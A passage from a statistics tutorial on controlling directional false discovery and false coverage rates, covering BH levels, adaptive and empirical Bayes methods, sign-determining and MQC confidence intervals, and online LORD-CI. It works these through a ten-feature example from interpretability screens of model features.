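In *Adaptive Sign Error Control*, Yu and Hoff (2018) explain intuitively why level q is stricter than necessary when no effect is zero. If all effects are tiny, a p-value cutoff of α selects about αm of the m features, and about half of those have the wrong sign. BH allows for αm errors, twice the expected αm/2, so doubling the level corrects for the difference.

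For weak statements, level 2q is valid even if some effects are zero. Guo and Romano (2016), in *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence*, split the question about each feature into two hypotheses, θ ≤ 0 and θ > 0. Exactly one of them is true, so a false statement about a feature can come from only one tail of its distribution. For instance, if θ = 0, the statement is false only when the researcher calls the effect positive. At level 2q, that tail has probability at most rᵢq/m, so each feature contributes at most q/m to the weak directional FDR, and the total is at most q. Guo and Romano also show that the rate equals q when all effects are zero, so the cutoffs cannot be raised further.

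In the example, the researcher also selects the estimates −1.9, 1.75 and 1.50 at level 2q. The researcher may call five features positive, but must describe the two with estimates of −3.2 and −1.9 as "zero or negative".

Strict statements at level 2q are riskier, because either sign is wrong when the effect is zero, so each zero effect contributes up to 2q/m. The bound becomes q(1 + m₀/m), which approaches 2q as the proportion of zero effects grows. Leung and Tran (2022), in *Adaptive Procedures for Directional False Discovery Rate Control*, simulated 1,000 independent features with a target of 10%. Under the level-2q rule, the error rate exceeded the target visibly when half of the effects were zero, and severely when 80% were.

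The choice of level for strict statements therefore depends on whether a listed feature could plausibly have an effect of exactly zero. This is unlikely when the output is a logit. A feature that fires on some of the prompts rarely has an average effect of exactly zero, and a feature that changes nothing has an estimate of exactly zero, so it never gets onto the list. Level 2q then seems defensible. When the output is sampled text, a feature that does nothing can still have a nonzero estimate, so level q is safer.

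### Estimating the share of zero effects

BH sets its cutoff as if every feature could have a zero effect. Adaptive procedures estimate the share of zero effects from the data and relax the cutoff accordingly. Leung and Tran prove that one of these procedures, by John Storey and colleagues, also controls the mixed directional FDR when each finding is assigned a sign.

The estimate uses the large p-values. For a feature with no effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of such features have p-values above 0.5. Features with strong effects rarely do. For a value λ chosen in advance, the estimated share is

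π̂ = (number of p-values above λ + 1) / ((1 − λ)m).

The researcher then runs BH at level q/π̂ and reports no direction whose p-value is above λ. With λ = 0.5, two of the ten example p-values are above λ, so π̂ = 3/5 = 0.6 and the level is 0.167. The sixth p-value, 0.080, is below its new cutoff of 0.100, but the seventh, 0.134, is above its cutoff of 0.117. The researcher therefore reports six directions, all of them strict.

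The proof assumes that the estimates are independent, that estimates of zero effects have a known, symmetric distribution, and that larger estimates are always stronger evidence for larger effects over smaller ones. Normal errors with a known standard deviation satisfy the last two conditions. The proof also requires a fixed λ. When Leung and Tran chose λ from the data, the error rate rose slightly above the target in some simulations with 80% zero effects.

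The adaptive procedure is more lenient than BH at level 2q only if π̂ is below one half. This requires a fair number of clearly nonzero effects, because tiny effects produce large p-values just as zero effects do. In the simulations without any zero effects, the level-2q rule found about as many correct directions as the adaptive procedures when effects were small, and fewer when effects were large. If a screen covers thousands of features and most have almost no effect, π̂ will be near 1 and adaptation will help little.

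### A probability of a wrong sign for each feature

BH gives no error probability for any one feature. *False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) proposes one called the *local false sign rate*, which is the smaller of P(θ ≤ 0) and P(θ ≥ 0) given the data, where θ is the feature's effect. For example, if an effect is negative with probability 0.95, zero with probability 0.03 and positive with probability 0.02, the best guess is "negative" and the local false sign rate is 0.05. The average of these rates over a list of features estimates the share whose reported direction is wrong.

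These probabilities require a prior, a distribution of true effects across features. Stephens's method, ash, estimates the prior from the same data (empirical Bayes). It assumes that effects are independent draws from a distribution with a single peak at zero. In the simplest version, this distribution is a mixture of exact zeros and normal distributions of many widths, and the software fits the mixture weights to the estimates and their standard errors. If the prior is right, the probabilities remain valid after selection, because they already condition on the data that the researcher used to select.

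The ten example features show how much depends on the prior. Consider two priors with the same overall spread:

- All effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1.97, the best-fitting value. The estimate 2.2 then has a local false sign rate of 2.5%. The average rate stays below 10% for the top nine features, even though the ninth, −0.5, has a 33% chance of having the wrong sign.
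- Half of the effects are exactly zero, and the rest come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2.78. The estimate 2.2 now has a rate of 27%, and only the top three features keep the average below 10%.

The ten estimates are only about five times as probable under the all-normal prior as under the half-zero one, which is weak evidence for reporting nine directions rather than three. Thousands of features would determine the shape of the prior much better. However, as Stephens points out, no amount of data can distinguish exact zeros from tiny effects. The software is therefore biased towards a large share of zeros. A prior without zeros gives more accurate rates if no effects are exactly zero, but rates that are too low if some are.

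Stephens argues that the local false sign rate is less sensitive to this problem than the probability that an effect is zero. When an estimate is 0, the effect could have any probability of being exactly zero, but a guess at its sign has at most a 50% chance of being right. The advantage is greatest when many effects are tiny. In the example above, where the nonzero effects are mostly large, the local false sign rate still depends heavily on the assumed share of zeros.

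The single-peak assumption can also fail. Stephens considers strongly two-peaked effects unlikely in most applications, and found only modest errors in the sign rates when he simulated them. But in Leung and Tran's simulations, where many of the effect distributions had several peaks, ash severely exceeded the 10% target in some settings with 20% or 50% zero effects. Small samples also cause problems because they make the standard errors unreliable.

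Another assumption is that the size of an effect is unrelated to its standard error. Under this assumption, ash treats an imprecise estimate as less reliable than a precise one with the same z-score. The assumption can be wrong in a feature screen, because if researchers average over all prompts, a rarely active feature has both a small average effect and a small standard error. Stephens offers a version of the model in which effects grow with their standard errors, and suggests estimating the strength of this relationship from the data.

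Yu and Hoff use a prior to set one cutoff for the whole list. In simulations with 5,000 features, when the assumed family of distributions was correct, their method found many more signs than BH at level q or 2q and kept the error rate near the 10% target. When 1% of the effects were large and the rest clustered near zero, BH at level 2q did better overall.

A researcher can also use a prior without assuming it is correct. ZDIRECT, Leung and Tran's other procedure, first hides part of each estimate. For a feature with no effect, the values −0.67, 0 and 0.67 divide the normal distribution into four equally probable parts. The procedure pairs each value in an outer part with one in the inner part next to it, then fits the prior without information about which is real. For example, an estimate of 2.2 appears as "2.2 or 0.03". If the effect is zero, both are equally likely, so the procedure uses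 the number of real values in the inner parts to estimate the number of wrong directions among those in the outer parts.

ZDIRECT then discards features one by one, starting with the highest estimated local false sign rates, until (inner values + 1)/(outer values) is at most q. A bad prior orders the features poorly and reduces the number of findings, but the mixed directional FDR stays below q if the estimates are independent. Any list ZDIRECT reports must contain at least 1/q features, which is ten here. Two of the example estimates, −0.5 and 0.2, are inner values, so at most eight features could qualify and ZDIRECT reports none. It is better suited to large screens, especially if most effects have the same sign.

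Some related methods have different guarantees. Tian, Liang and Li (2025), in *A powerful procedure that controls the false discovery rate with directional information*, use the signs of the estimates to find more nonzero effects, but they control the ordinary FDR. For linear models, *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) controls false claims in one direction chosen beforehand.

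### Checking signs on new prompts

All of these methods need trustworthy standard errors. Loper and Regier (2024) repeat the measurement instead of relying on standard errors in *Model-Free Error Assessment for Breadth-First Studies, with Applications to Cell-Perturbation Experiments*. They assume only that each sign in the repeat is correct with probability at least one half. If an original sign is wrong, the repeat therefore disagrees with it at least half the time, so the share of wrong original signs is at most twice the expected share of disagreements.

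If a researcher measures 200 reported features again on new prompts and 14 signs change, the 7% disagreement suggests that at most about 14% of the original directions are wrong. A confidence limit requires groups of features whose repeat measurements are independent of each other, which a single shared set of prompts does not provide. Many sign changes would not show that the original signs were wrong, because a very noisy repeat may change half the signs even if every original sign was right.

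### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

An effect can be negligible even when its reported direction is correct. If the standard error is 0.010 in log-probability, an estimate of 4.1 standard errors corresponds to an average change of 0.041, or about 4% in the probability of the answer. With 100 times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.001, and a change of only 0.4% would have the same z-score and the same place on the list. Large prompt sets therefore produce long lists of directions, many of which may be useless to an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour.

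Weinstein and Yekutieli reanalysed a neuroscience study of 16 people that correlated activity at many points in the brain with aversion to financial losses. Directional BH at level 0.1 gave strict signs for 18,844 correlations, and at level 0.2 it gave weak signs for 43,804. When they looked instead for correlations above 0.2 or below −0.2, they found nine.

Researchers can combine BH with a minimum-effect test by changing the p-value. Suppose that only effects larger than one standard error matter in the ten-feature example. The new p-value is the highest probability, over all θ between −1 and 1, of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. It is 0.001 for the estimate 4.1, 0.014 for −3.2 and 0.055 for 2.6. BH at level q then reports only the features with estimates 4.1 and −3.2, half as many as before. This establishes that each effect exceeds the chosen minimum in size,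 but readers who care about a different minimum would need an interval.

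## Building intervals that settle the direction

Unlike a list of directions, a sign-determining interval also gives information about the size of an effect. For example, an interval from 0.15 to 4.25 establishes that an effect is positive and limits how small or large it can be.

If a researcher chooses one feature in advance and reports its ordinary interval only when the interval determines the sign, the FCR stays at or below the interval's non-coverage level q. This guarantee fails with many features.

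In the extreme case, the features are independent and none has an effect. If the researcher reports every 90% interval that excludes zero, all of the reported intervals are wrong, so the FCR is the probability of reporting at least one. That is 10% for one feature, 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% for ten, and over 99.9% for a hundred. The reported intervals therefore have to be wider.

### The FCR adjustment

Benjamini and Yekutieli made the width depend on the number of intervals reported. A researcher who examines m features and reports R of them builds each reported interval at non-coverage level Rq/m instead of q. Roughly, if the researcher built intervals at this level for all m features, about Rq of them would miss the true effect. Even if all of these were among the R reported intervals, the share of reported intervals that miss would be Rq/R = q.

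With 10,000 features and q = 0.05, reporting 200 features gives a level of 0.001, so the usual symmetric interval extends 3.29 standard errors to each side. Reporting 20 features gives a level of 0.0001, and the interval extends 3.89 standard errors to each side. A Bonferroni interval would extend 4.56 standard errors to each side in both cases.

The rough argument treats R as fixed, but a feature's own estimate can affect how many features make the list. For selection rules in general, the adjustment therefore replaces R with a quantity called R-min, computed separately for each reported feature. The researcher keeps the other estimates as they are, considers every value of Yᵢ at which feature i would still be on the list, and takes the smallest list that results:

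R-min(i) = the smallest number of features reported, over all values of Yᵢ for which feature i is reported.

The interval for feature i then has level R-min(i) × q/m.

For many rules, R-min equals R. If the researcher always reports the top 20 features, the list has 20 features whatever the estimates are. If the researcher reports every feature beyond a fixed cutoff, changing Yᵢ while keeping it beyond the cutoff does not affect whether the other features are reported.

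The two quantities differ if, for example, the researcher reports the feature with the largest absolute estimate and every feature whose absolute estimate is within one standard error of it. In the ten-feature example from the previous section, the researcher would report the estimates 4.1 and −3.2. But if either estimate were much larger in absolute value, the researcher would report only that feature. R-min is therefore 1 for both, and with q = 0.10 their intervals must be computed at level 0.01 instead of 0.02.

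The adjusted intervals are valid but may not settle the direction of an effect. If the researcher reports the top five of the ten features, the level is 0.05, and the interval around −1.9 runs from −3.86 to 0.06, so it includes both negative and positive values.

### Letting the intervals choose the features

Weinstein and Yekutieli solve this by reversing the order of the two steps. They fix the type of interval first and let it determine which features to report:

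1. Rank the features by the absolute value of their estimates, largest first.
2. For each r from 1 to m, build the interval for the feature ranked r at level rq/m. Find R, the largest r for which this interval settles the sign. If there is no such r, report nothing.
3. Report the top R features, each with its interval at level Rq/m.

With the symmetric interval, the ten-feature example works out as follows:

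| r | Estimate | Level rq/m | Half-width | Interval at this level | Reported interval (level 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 2.576 | (1.52, 6.68) | (2.05, 6.15) |
| 2 | −3.2 | 0.02 | 2.326 | (−5.53, −0.87) | (−5.25, −1.15) |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 2.170 | (0.43, 4.77) | (0.55, 4.65) |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 2.054 | (0.15, 4.25) | (0.15, 4.25) |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.05 | 1.960 | (−3.86, 0.06) | none |
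| 6 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.881 | (−0.13, 3.63) | none |
| 7 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 1.812 | (−0.31, 3.31) | none |

The intervals for the remaining three features also contain zero, so R = 4. The final level is 4 × 0.10/10 = 0.04, with a half-width of 2.054. Unadjusted 90% intervals, with a half-width of 1.645, would have settled the sign for six features.

The four features are the same ones that directional BH reports at level q. Symmetric intervals always give this match, because a symmetric interval excludes zero at level rq/m exactly when the two-sided p-value is below rq/m. A researcher who has run directional BH can therefore add intervals without losing any findings. These intervals never contain zero, so the stated directions can be strict.

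The intervals also distinguish between findings that look the same in a list of signs. The effect estimated at 4.1 is at least 2.05 standard errors, while the one estimated at 2.2 could be as small as 0.15. If the standard error is 0.010 in log-probability, 0.15 standard errors is a change of 0.0015, which few engineers would care about.

Step 2 finds the largest r for which the r-th interval settles the sign, even if smaller values of r fail. Suppose the top four estimates were 2.10, 2.08, 2.07 and 2.06. The first three intervals would contain zero at levels 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, but the fourth would settle the sign at level 0.04. All four features could then be reported, because at level 0.04 the interval for any estimate beyond 2.054 settles the sign.

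### The theorem and its conditions

Weinstein and Yekutieli prove that the procedure keeps the FCR at or below q under four conditions:

- The estimates are independent, and their errors follow a known distribution that is symmetric around zero.
- The marginal interval is valid. At every level α, it misses the true effect with probability at most α, whatever that effect is.
- The intervals are nested. For the same estimate, an interval at a higher non-coverage level lies inside the interval at a lower one.
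- The intervals are symmetric and move with the estimate. The interval for −y is the mirror image of the interval for y, apart from whether an endpoint at zero belongs to it. For positive y, the lower endpoint never falls as y grows.

This theorem does not require the error distribution to have a single peak, although some interval shapes do. Whenever the reported direction is wrong, the interval misses the true value, so the weak directional FDR is also at most q.

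The usual symmetric interval meets the last three conditions when the errors are normal with a known standard deviation. The mirror-image condition rules out some useful designs, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. For example, *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* (2024) proposes intervals that are more informative in one direction, chosen beforehand, than in the other.

### Why the procedure works

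The proof shows that once a feature is on the list, its own estimate no longer affects R, so the FCR adjustment can use R as R-min.

Let τ(r) be the smallest absolute estimate at which the interval at level rq/m settles the sign. In the example, τ(4) = 2.054 and τ(5) = 1.960. Since the intervals are nested, τ(r) never increases with r. Since they are symmetric and move with the estimate, they also settle the sign for every estimate whose absolute value exceeds τ(r). R is therefore the largest r for which the feature ranked r has an absolute estimate of at least τ(r).

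As in the proof for directional BH, let Rᵢ be the number of features the procedure would report if feature i had an infinitely large estimate and the others were unchanged. This number depends only on the other estimates. There are two cases for the real estimate:

- If |Yᵢ| is at least τ(Rᵢ), there are still Rᵢ features with absolute estimates of at least τ(Rᵢ), so R is not smaller than Rᵢ. R is not larger either. Lowering one estimate from infinity cannot raise the value at any rank, so every r above Rᵢ that failed before fails again. Hence R = Rᵢ, and feature i is on the list.
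- If |Yᵢ| is below τ(Rᵢ), R is still at most Rᵢ, for the same reason. Every feature on the list then has an absolute estimate of at least τ(R), which is no smaller than τ(Rᵢ). Feature i falls short of this and is not on the list.

For the feature with estimate 2.2, Rᵢ = 4. The procedure would still report four features if this estimate were any other value above 2.054 or below −2.054. For the feature with estimate −1.9, Rᵢ = 5, so it needed an absolute estimate of at least 1.960 to be reported.

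The rest is a sum over features. Each reported interval that misses adds 1/R to the proportion of errors, and R = Rᵢ whenever feature i is on the list. So

(1) FCR = Σᵢ E[ 1{feature i is reported and its interval misses θᵢ} / Rᵢ ]

(2) ≤ Σᵢ E[ P(the interval at level Rᵢq/m misses θᵢ, given the other estimates) / Rᵢ ]

(3) ≤ Σᵢ E[ (Rᵢq/m) / Rᵢ ] = m × q/m = q.

Only the step from line 2 to line 3 needs independence. The other estimates determine Rᵢ. If Yᵢ is independent of them, it keeps its usual distribution given their values, and the marginal guarantee holds at level Rᵢq/m. If the estimates are correlated, the others carry information about the error in Yᵢ, and the chance of a miss can exceed this level. The same calculation proves the general FCR adjustment if R-min(i) replaces Rᵢ and line 1 becomes an inequality.

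Line 2 also counts misses by intervals that the researcher never reports, which makes the procedure stricter than necessary. With symmetric intervals, this wastes at most half of the permitted error, because an estimate that is too far from zero by more than the half-width is always on the list. For each feature, this happens with probability Rᵢq/(2m). The FCR therefore lies between q/2 and q, as Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2005. The loss is greatest for effects close to the cutoff, where an estimate that is too low by that much is usually not on the list.

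*General ways to improve FCR-adjusted selective confidence intervals* calls the 2005 intervals "uniformly inflated" and proposes two ways to narrow them, one of which includes the selection event in the calculation.

### Intervals that condition on selection

Another approach is to select the features first, for instance with directional BH, and then compute each interval from the distribution of Yᵢ given that it passed the cutoff. This *conditional* interval covers the true effect with probability 1 − q for every reported feature, which also keeps the FCR at or below q. The interval is nearly as short as the unadjusted one when the estimate is far beyond the cutoff. In the example, the interval around an estimate of 10 would extend about 1.64 to each side instead of 2.05.

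However, conditional intervals often fail to settle the sign. The estimate 2.2 had to pass a cutoff of 2.054. If the feature had no effect, its estimate would have a 4.0% chance of passing and a 2.8% chance of being at least as far from zero as 2.2. Therefore, among features with no effect that pass, 70% would have estimates at least that far from zero. The corresponding percentages are 23% for 2.6 and 3% for −3.2. A 90% conditional interval based on these probabilities excludes zero only if this percentage is below 10%, so it would settle the sign for only two of the four features.

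Weinstein and Yekutieli prove by contradiction that no conditional interval with a non-coverage level α below one half can always settle the sign after selection.

- If θ = 0, every interval that contains only positive values is wrong, so such intervals appear with probability at most α.
- If θ is slightly above zero, every interval that contains only zero and negative values is wrong, so these also appear with probability at most α. The probability changes continuously with θ, so the same limit holds at θ = 0.

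At θ = 0, the two probabilities would then sum to at most 2α, which is below 1. But they must sum to 1 if every interval settles the sign.

Weinstein and Yekutieli computed conditional intervals for the 43,804 correlations that BH at level 0.2 selected in the loss-aversion study. Although they used a type of interval designed to determine the sign often, 64% of the intervals still included both positive and negative values.

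Reporting only the intervals that exclude zero can lower their coverage. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019) simulated this in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*. They drew 10,000 effects, about 80% of them practically zero and the rest equal to 2 standard errors, and a valid rule selected 76. Of the 76 conditional 90% intervals, 52 contained both positive and negative values. Almost half of the remaining 24 missed the true effect. Recomputing these 24 to account for the extra selection restored coverage, but 16 of them then contained both signs, leaving eight that settled the sign. The adjusted marginal intervals settled the sign for all 76.

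Conditional intervals are a good choice when the researcher has selected features for some other reason and can accept intervals that leave the direction undetermined. In another simulation, where every estimate beyond 3 was reported, Weinstein and Ramdas found them considerably shorter than adjusted marginal intervals. Adjusted marginal intervals are better when a report must give a direction with every interval.

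### Questions other than the sign

A researcher can use the same procedure to look for effects beyond a minimum size δ. In step 2, the researcher finds the largest r for which the interval contains only values above δ or only values below −δ. Nothing else changes, and the FCR stays at or below q under the same conditions.

With δ = 1 in the ten-feature example, the symmetric interval for 4.1 at level 0.01 runs from 1.52 to 6.68, entirely above 1. At level 0.02, the interval for −3.2 ends at −0.87, short of −1, and every later interval also fails, so the researcher reports one feature. BH with minimum-effect p-values reported two, including −3.2. The symmetric interval finds fewer because it allots half of its permitted error to the side away from zero. Weinstein and Yekutieli give an adapted interval that clears the threshold at estimates closer to zero, and with it the procedure reports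 both features.

Filtering the earlier results is not a valid shortcut. Two of the four intervals at level 0.04 lie beyond ±1: (2.05, 6.15) and (−5.25, −1.15). Reporting only these would be a second selection, and the adjustment for a list of two requires level 0.02. In the loss-aversion study, one version of the procedure settled the sign of 36,131 correlations. The intervals for the nine correlations beyond 0.2 had a non-coverage level about 4,000 times lower than the intervals for those 36,131.

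Ranking features by |Y| no longer works when the minimum is set in the output's own units, because standard errors differ between features. A log-probability of 0.02 is two standard errors for a feature whose standard error is 0.010, but only one if the standard error is 0.020. The researcher can instead rank features by the smallest non-coverage level at which each interval clears its own threshold, which Weinstein and Ramdas show is a valid p-value. The proof above still applies, since it only requires that changing one feature's estimate does not change the other features' p-values.

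Researchers may also want a second interval for each reported feature, such as one for its effect on fluency when they selected it for its effect on refusals. If the two measurements are independent, for example because they come from separate prompts, the second interval needs no adjustment, because the selection did not use the second measurement. Weinstein and Yekutieli show that the expected share of reported features with at least one interval that misses the true value is then q₁ + (1 − q₁) × FCR₂, where q₁ is the exact non-coverage level of the unadjusted interval and FCR₂ is the false coverage rate of the adjusted ones. If both are 5%, the result is 9.75%.

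### Features examined one after another

The procedure needs all the estimates before it can rank them. A team that studies one feature a week and publishes each result immediately cannot wait for this. Weinstein and Ramdas developed an online version, LORD-CI, in which the level for each feature depends only on which earlier features the team reported. The levels must satisfy one rule at every point in the sequence:

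sum of all levels used so far ≤ q × max(number of intervals reported so far, 1).

Every feature examined uses up part of this allowance, whether or not the team reports it, and every report after the first adds q. Weinstein and Ramdas give an explicit formula. The team chooses a starting amount W₀ between 0 and q and a non-increasing sequence of weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to one. If t₁, t₂, … are the positions of the features reported so far, the level for feature i is

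αᵢ = γᵢW₀ + γ₍ᵢ₋ₜ₁₎(q − W₀) + q × (γ₍ᵢ₋ₜ₂₎ + γ₍ᵢ₋ₜ₃₎ + …).

The starting amount pays for the first term, and each report starts a new stream of allowance that the weights spread over later features. For an illustration, let q = 0.10, W₀ = 0.05 and the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose four of the ten features arrive in this order:

| Position | Estimate | Level αᵢ | Half-width | Reported interval |
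|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0250 | 2.241 | none |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.0125 | 2.498 | (1.60, 6.60) |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.0313 | 2.154 | (0.05, 4.35) |
| 4 | −1.9 | 0.0656 | 1.841 | (−3.74, −0.06) |

The order of the features affects which ones the team reports. If the estimate of 2.2 had come second, its interval would have contained zero, and the team would not have reported it. The feature with an estimate of −1.9 benefits from following two findings. Weights that halve each time also leave almost no allowance after a long run without findings, so a real study should use weights that fall more slowly.

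Weinstein and Ramdas prove that the FCR is at most q at any position fixed in advance, if reporting an additional feature can never prevent a later one from being reported. Sign-determining selection meets this condition, because more reports mean higher levels and therefore narrower intervals. The share of wrong directions is then also at most q. The proof again requires independent estimates, and the team must set each feature's level and selection rule before seeing that feature's estimate, using only the record of which earlier features it reported.

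For other selection rules, they instead bound the expected number of wrong intervals divided by the expected number reported. That theorem needs a small correction, because if all effects are zero and the team reports only intervals that determine the sign, every reported interval is wrong and the ratio is 1. The argument works if the denominator is changed to the expected value of max(R, 1), where R is the number of intervals reported.

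The online procedure reports fewer features because it decides on each one before seeing the later estimates. Weinstein and Ramdas simulated 10,000 features, about 90% with effects of 0.001 standard errors in either direction and the rest with effects of 1 or more. With a target FCR of 10% and symmetric intervals, the online procedure reported 133 features on average, and its actual FCR was only 3%. The ranking procedure, which uses all the estimates at once, would report about 245. A researcher who ablates every feature of an autoencoder in one run should therefore use the ranking procedure and keep the online one for studies that have to publish results as they go.

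## Choosing the shape of the interval

The ranking procedure works with any marginal interval that meets the conditions of its theorem. With the symmetric interval, it reported four of the ten example features. Other intervals determine the sign at smaller estimates, so the researcher can report more features. However, some of these intervals give little information about the size of the effect.

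*Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* follows the priorities of the statistician John Tukey, who wanted to know an effect's direction first, then its minimum size, then its maximum. The interval's *near endpoint*, the one closer to zero, gives the minimum, and its *far endpoint* gives the maximum. In the interval from 0.15 to 4.25, the near endpoint is 0.15.

### How tests produce an interval

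Statisticians can build a confidence interval from tests, one for each possible value of the true effect θ. For each value they choose an *acceptance region*, a range that contains the estimate Y with probability 1 − α if that value is the true effect. The interval consists of every value whose acceptance region contains the observed estimate, plus any gaps between those values. It contains θ whenever Y falls in the acceptance region for θ, so the coverage is at least 1 − α.

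For the usual symmetric interval at α = 0.06, the acceptance region extends 1.88 to each side of θ. The region for θ = 1 runs from −0.88 to 2.88, which contains the estimate 2.6, so the interval for 2.6 includes 1. The region for θ = 0.5 ends at 2.38, below 2.6, so the interval excludes 0.5. Repeating this for every θ gives the interval from 0.72 to 4.48.

Each region leaves out a total probability of α, here split into 0.03 above and 0.03 below. The split can be unequal and can vary with θ. Changing the split produces all the other interval shapes.

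### Why settling the sign early has a price

Consider an interval that treats both signs alike, and a feature whose true effect is barely above zero. The interval misses this effect in two cases:

- The estimate is negative and large enough to settle the sign. The interval then contains only zero and negative values.
- The estimate is positive and so large that the near endpoint has moved away from zero, past the true effect.

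Let c̄ be the size of estimate at which the interval settles the sign, and c̃ the size at which the near endpoint leaves zero. If Z is a standard normal variable, coverage of such tiny effects requires

P(Z ≥ c̄) + P(Z ≥ c̃) ≤ α.

At α = 0.06, the symmetric interval allots 0.03 to each term, so both cutoffs are 1.881. Lowering the cutoff for the sign to 1.635 uses 0.051 and leaves 0.009 for the second term, so the near endpoint stays at zero until the estimate reaches at least 2.366. Lowering it to 1.555 uses the whole 0.06, so the near endpoint stays at zero however large the estimate is, and the interval gets longer as the estimate grows.

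### Intervals between the two extremes

Let z(p) be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, so that z(0.025) = 1.96. The one-sided interval determines the sign at z(α), the smallest possible threshold, and then consists of the whole half-line. Using it in the ranking procedure is equivalent to running BH at level 2q and making weak statements.

Pratt's interval, which John Pratt proposed in 1961, also determines the sign once the estimate is more than z(α) from zero, but its far endpoint is only z(α) beyond the estimate. It therefore improves on the one-sided interval without any drawback. Its near endpoint still stays at zero however large the estimate is. At α = 0.06, an estimate of 10 gives an interval from 0 to 11.55, although an effect near zero would be extremely implausible.

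Benjamini, Hochberg and Stark (1998), in *Confidence Intervals with More Power to Determine the Sign*, proposed two compromises. One, the modified Pratt interval, limits the length of each acceptance region to a chosen multiple of the symmetric length. With a multiple of 1.3 and α = 0.05, the interval determines the sign once the estimate reaches 1.65, but its nearer endpoint stays at zero until the estimate reaches 3.45. Even for very large estimates, it is 1.3 times as long as the symmetric interval.

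Their other proposal, the quasi-conventional interval, becomes the symmetric interval when the estimate is large. Weinstein and Yekutieli describe it with a setting ψ, from 1/2 to just under 1, which divides the permitted error between the two cutoffs:

- c̄ = z(ψα), where the interval settles the sign.
- c̃ = z((1 − ψ)α), where the near endpoint leaves zero.

With ψ = 1/2, this is the symmetric interval. As ψ approaches 1, it approaches Pratt's interval.

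### The MQC interval

Much of the quasi-conventional interval's permitted error comes from intervals that nobody reports. At α = 0.06 and ψ = 0.85, its acceptance region for θ = 1 runs from −0.635 to 3.366, so estimates below −0.635 give intervals that miss θ = 1. But an estimate between −1.635 and −0.635 doesn't determine the sign, so the researcher never reports its interval. These unreported misses account for 0.047 of the permitted 0.06.

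Weinstein and Yekutieli adapted an idea from a 1994 paper by Helmut Finner to recover this error. They widen the intervals that contain both signs, which does no harm because the procedure discards them. The acceptance region for θ = 1 then begins at −1.635, so it can end at 2.591 instead of 3.366. An estimate of 2.6 now rules out θ = 1.

The result is the modified quasi-conventional (MQC) interval. It needs errors that are symmetric and single-peaked. For normal errors, let c = z(α/2) and h = c̄ + c, and define

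g(θ) = θ + z(α − P(Z ≥ c̄ + θ)).

This g(θ) is the upper end of the acceptance region for a positive θ up to h, and g⁻¹(y) is the largest θ at which g equals y. The interval for a positive estimate y is then:

| Estimate | MQC interval | Range of y when α = 0.06 and ψ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| y < c̄ | (−h, h) | below 1.635 |
| c̄ ≤ y < c̃ | (0, y + c) | 1.635 to 2.366 |
| c̃ ≤ y ≤ g(h) | (g⁻¹(y), y + c) | 2.366 to 5.07 |
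| g(h) < y < h + c | (h, y + c) | 5.07 to 5.40 |
| y ≥ h + c | (y − c, y + c) | 5.40 and above |

The intervals for negative estimates mirror those for positive estimates, except that they include an endpoint at zero. An estimate whose size is between the two cutoffs therefore supports the conclusion "positive" if it is positive, but only "zero or negative" if it is negative. The interval for a negative estimate excludes zero only when the estimate is −2.366 or lower.

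The formula holds for ψ up to a limit, which is above 0.999 at α = 0.1 and about 0.978 at α = 0.25. Weinstein and Yekutieli give separate formulas for larger values of ψ.

### The ten features again

The MQC interval determines the sign at level rq/m exactly when the two-sided p-value is at most 2ψrq/m, so the procedure selects the same features as BH at level 2ψq. With q = 0.10 and ψ = 0.85, that level is 0.17. The sixth-ranked feature qualifies because its estimate of 1.75 exceeds its threshold of 1.635. The seventh has an estimate of 1.50, which is below its threshold of 1.559, and every later feature also falls below its threshold. The researcher reports R = 6 features at level 0.06.

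| Estimate | Symmetric (R = 4) | Quasi-conventional (R = 6) | MQC (R = 6) | Pratt (R = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | (2.05, 6.15) | (2.22, 5.98) | (2.55, 5.98) | (0, 5.58) |
| −3.2 | (−5.25, −1.15) | (−5.08, −0.83) | (−5.08, −1.64) | (−4.68, 0] |
| 2.6 | (0.55, 4.65) | (0.23, 4.48) | (1.01, 4.48) | (0, 4.08) |
| 2.2 | (0.15, 4.25) | (0, 4.08) | (0, 4.08) | (0, 3.68) |
| −1.9 | none | (−3.78, 0] | (−3.78, 0] | (−3.38, 0] |
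| 1.75 | none | (0, 3.63) | (0, 3.63) | (0, 3.23) |
| 1.50 | none | none | none | (0, 2.98) |

Compared with the symmetric interval, MQC adds two features and gives higher minimum sizes for the three strongest. For the estimate 2.6, the minimum rises from 0.55 to 1.01 standard errors. The minimum falls only for the estimate 2.2, from 0.15 to zero. Pratt's interval adds one more feature but gives no minimum size for any of the seven.

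The near endpoint of the MQC interval also moves abruptly, staying at zero up to an estimate of 2.366 and then jumping to 0.73. Two features with almost the same estimate can therefore have quite different minimum sizes, and readers should give that difference little weight.

### How to set ψ

A higher ψ settles the sign earlier, but this doesn't always produce more findings. In the ten-feature example, MQC intervals give the following results:

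| ψ | Features reported | Sign settled from | Near endpoint leaves zero from | Interval for 2.2 | Interval for 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2.054 | 2.054 | (0.34, 4.25) | (0.83, 4.65) |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1.728 | 2.097 | (0.54, 4.08) | (1.02, 4.48) |
| 0.85 | 6 | 1.635 | 2.366 | (0, 4.08) | (1.01, 4.48) |
| 0.96 | 7 | 1.497 | 2.770 | (0, 4.01) | (0, 4.41) |

Every ψ from about 0.67 to 0.95 gives six features. Within that range, a higher value only makes the intervals less informative, so 0.70 would have been better than 0.85 here. But the researcher must fix ψ before seeing the estimates, and so can't know this when choosing.

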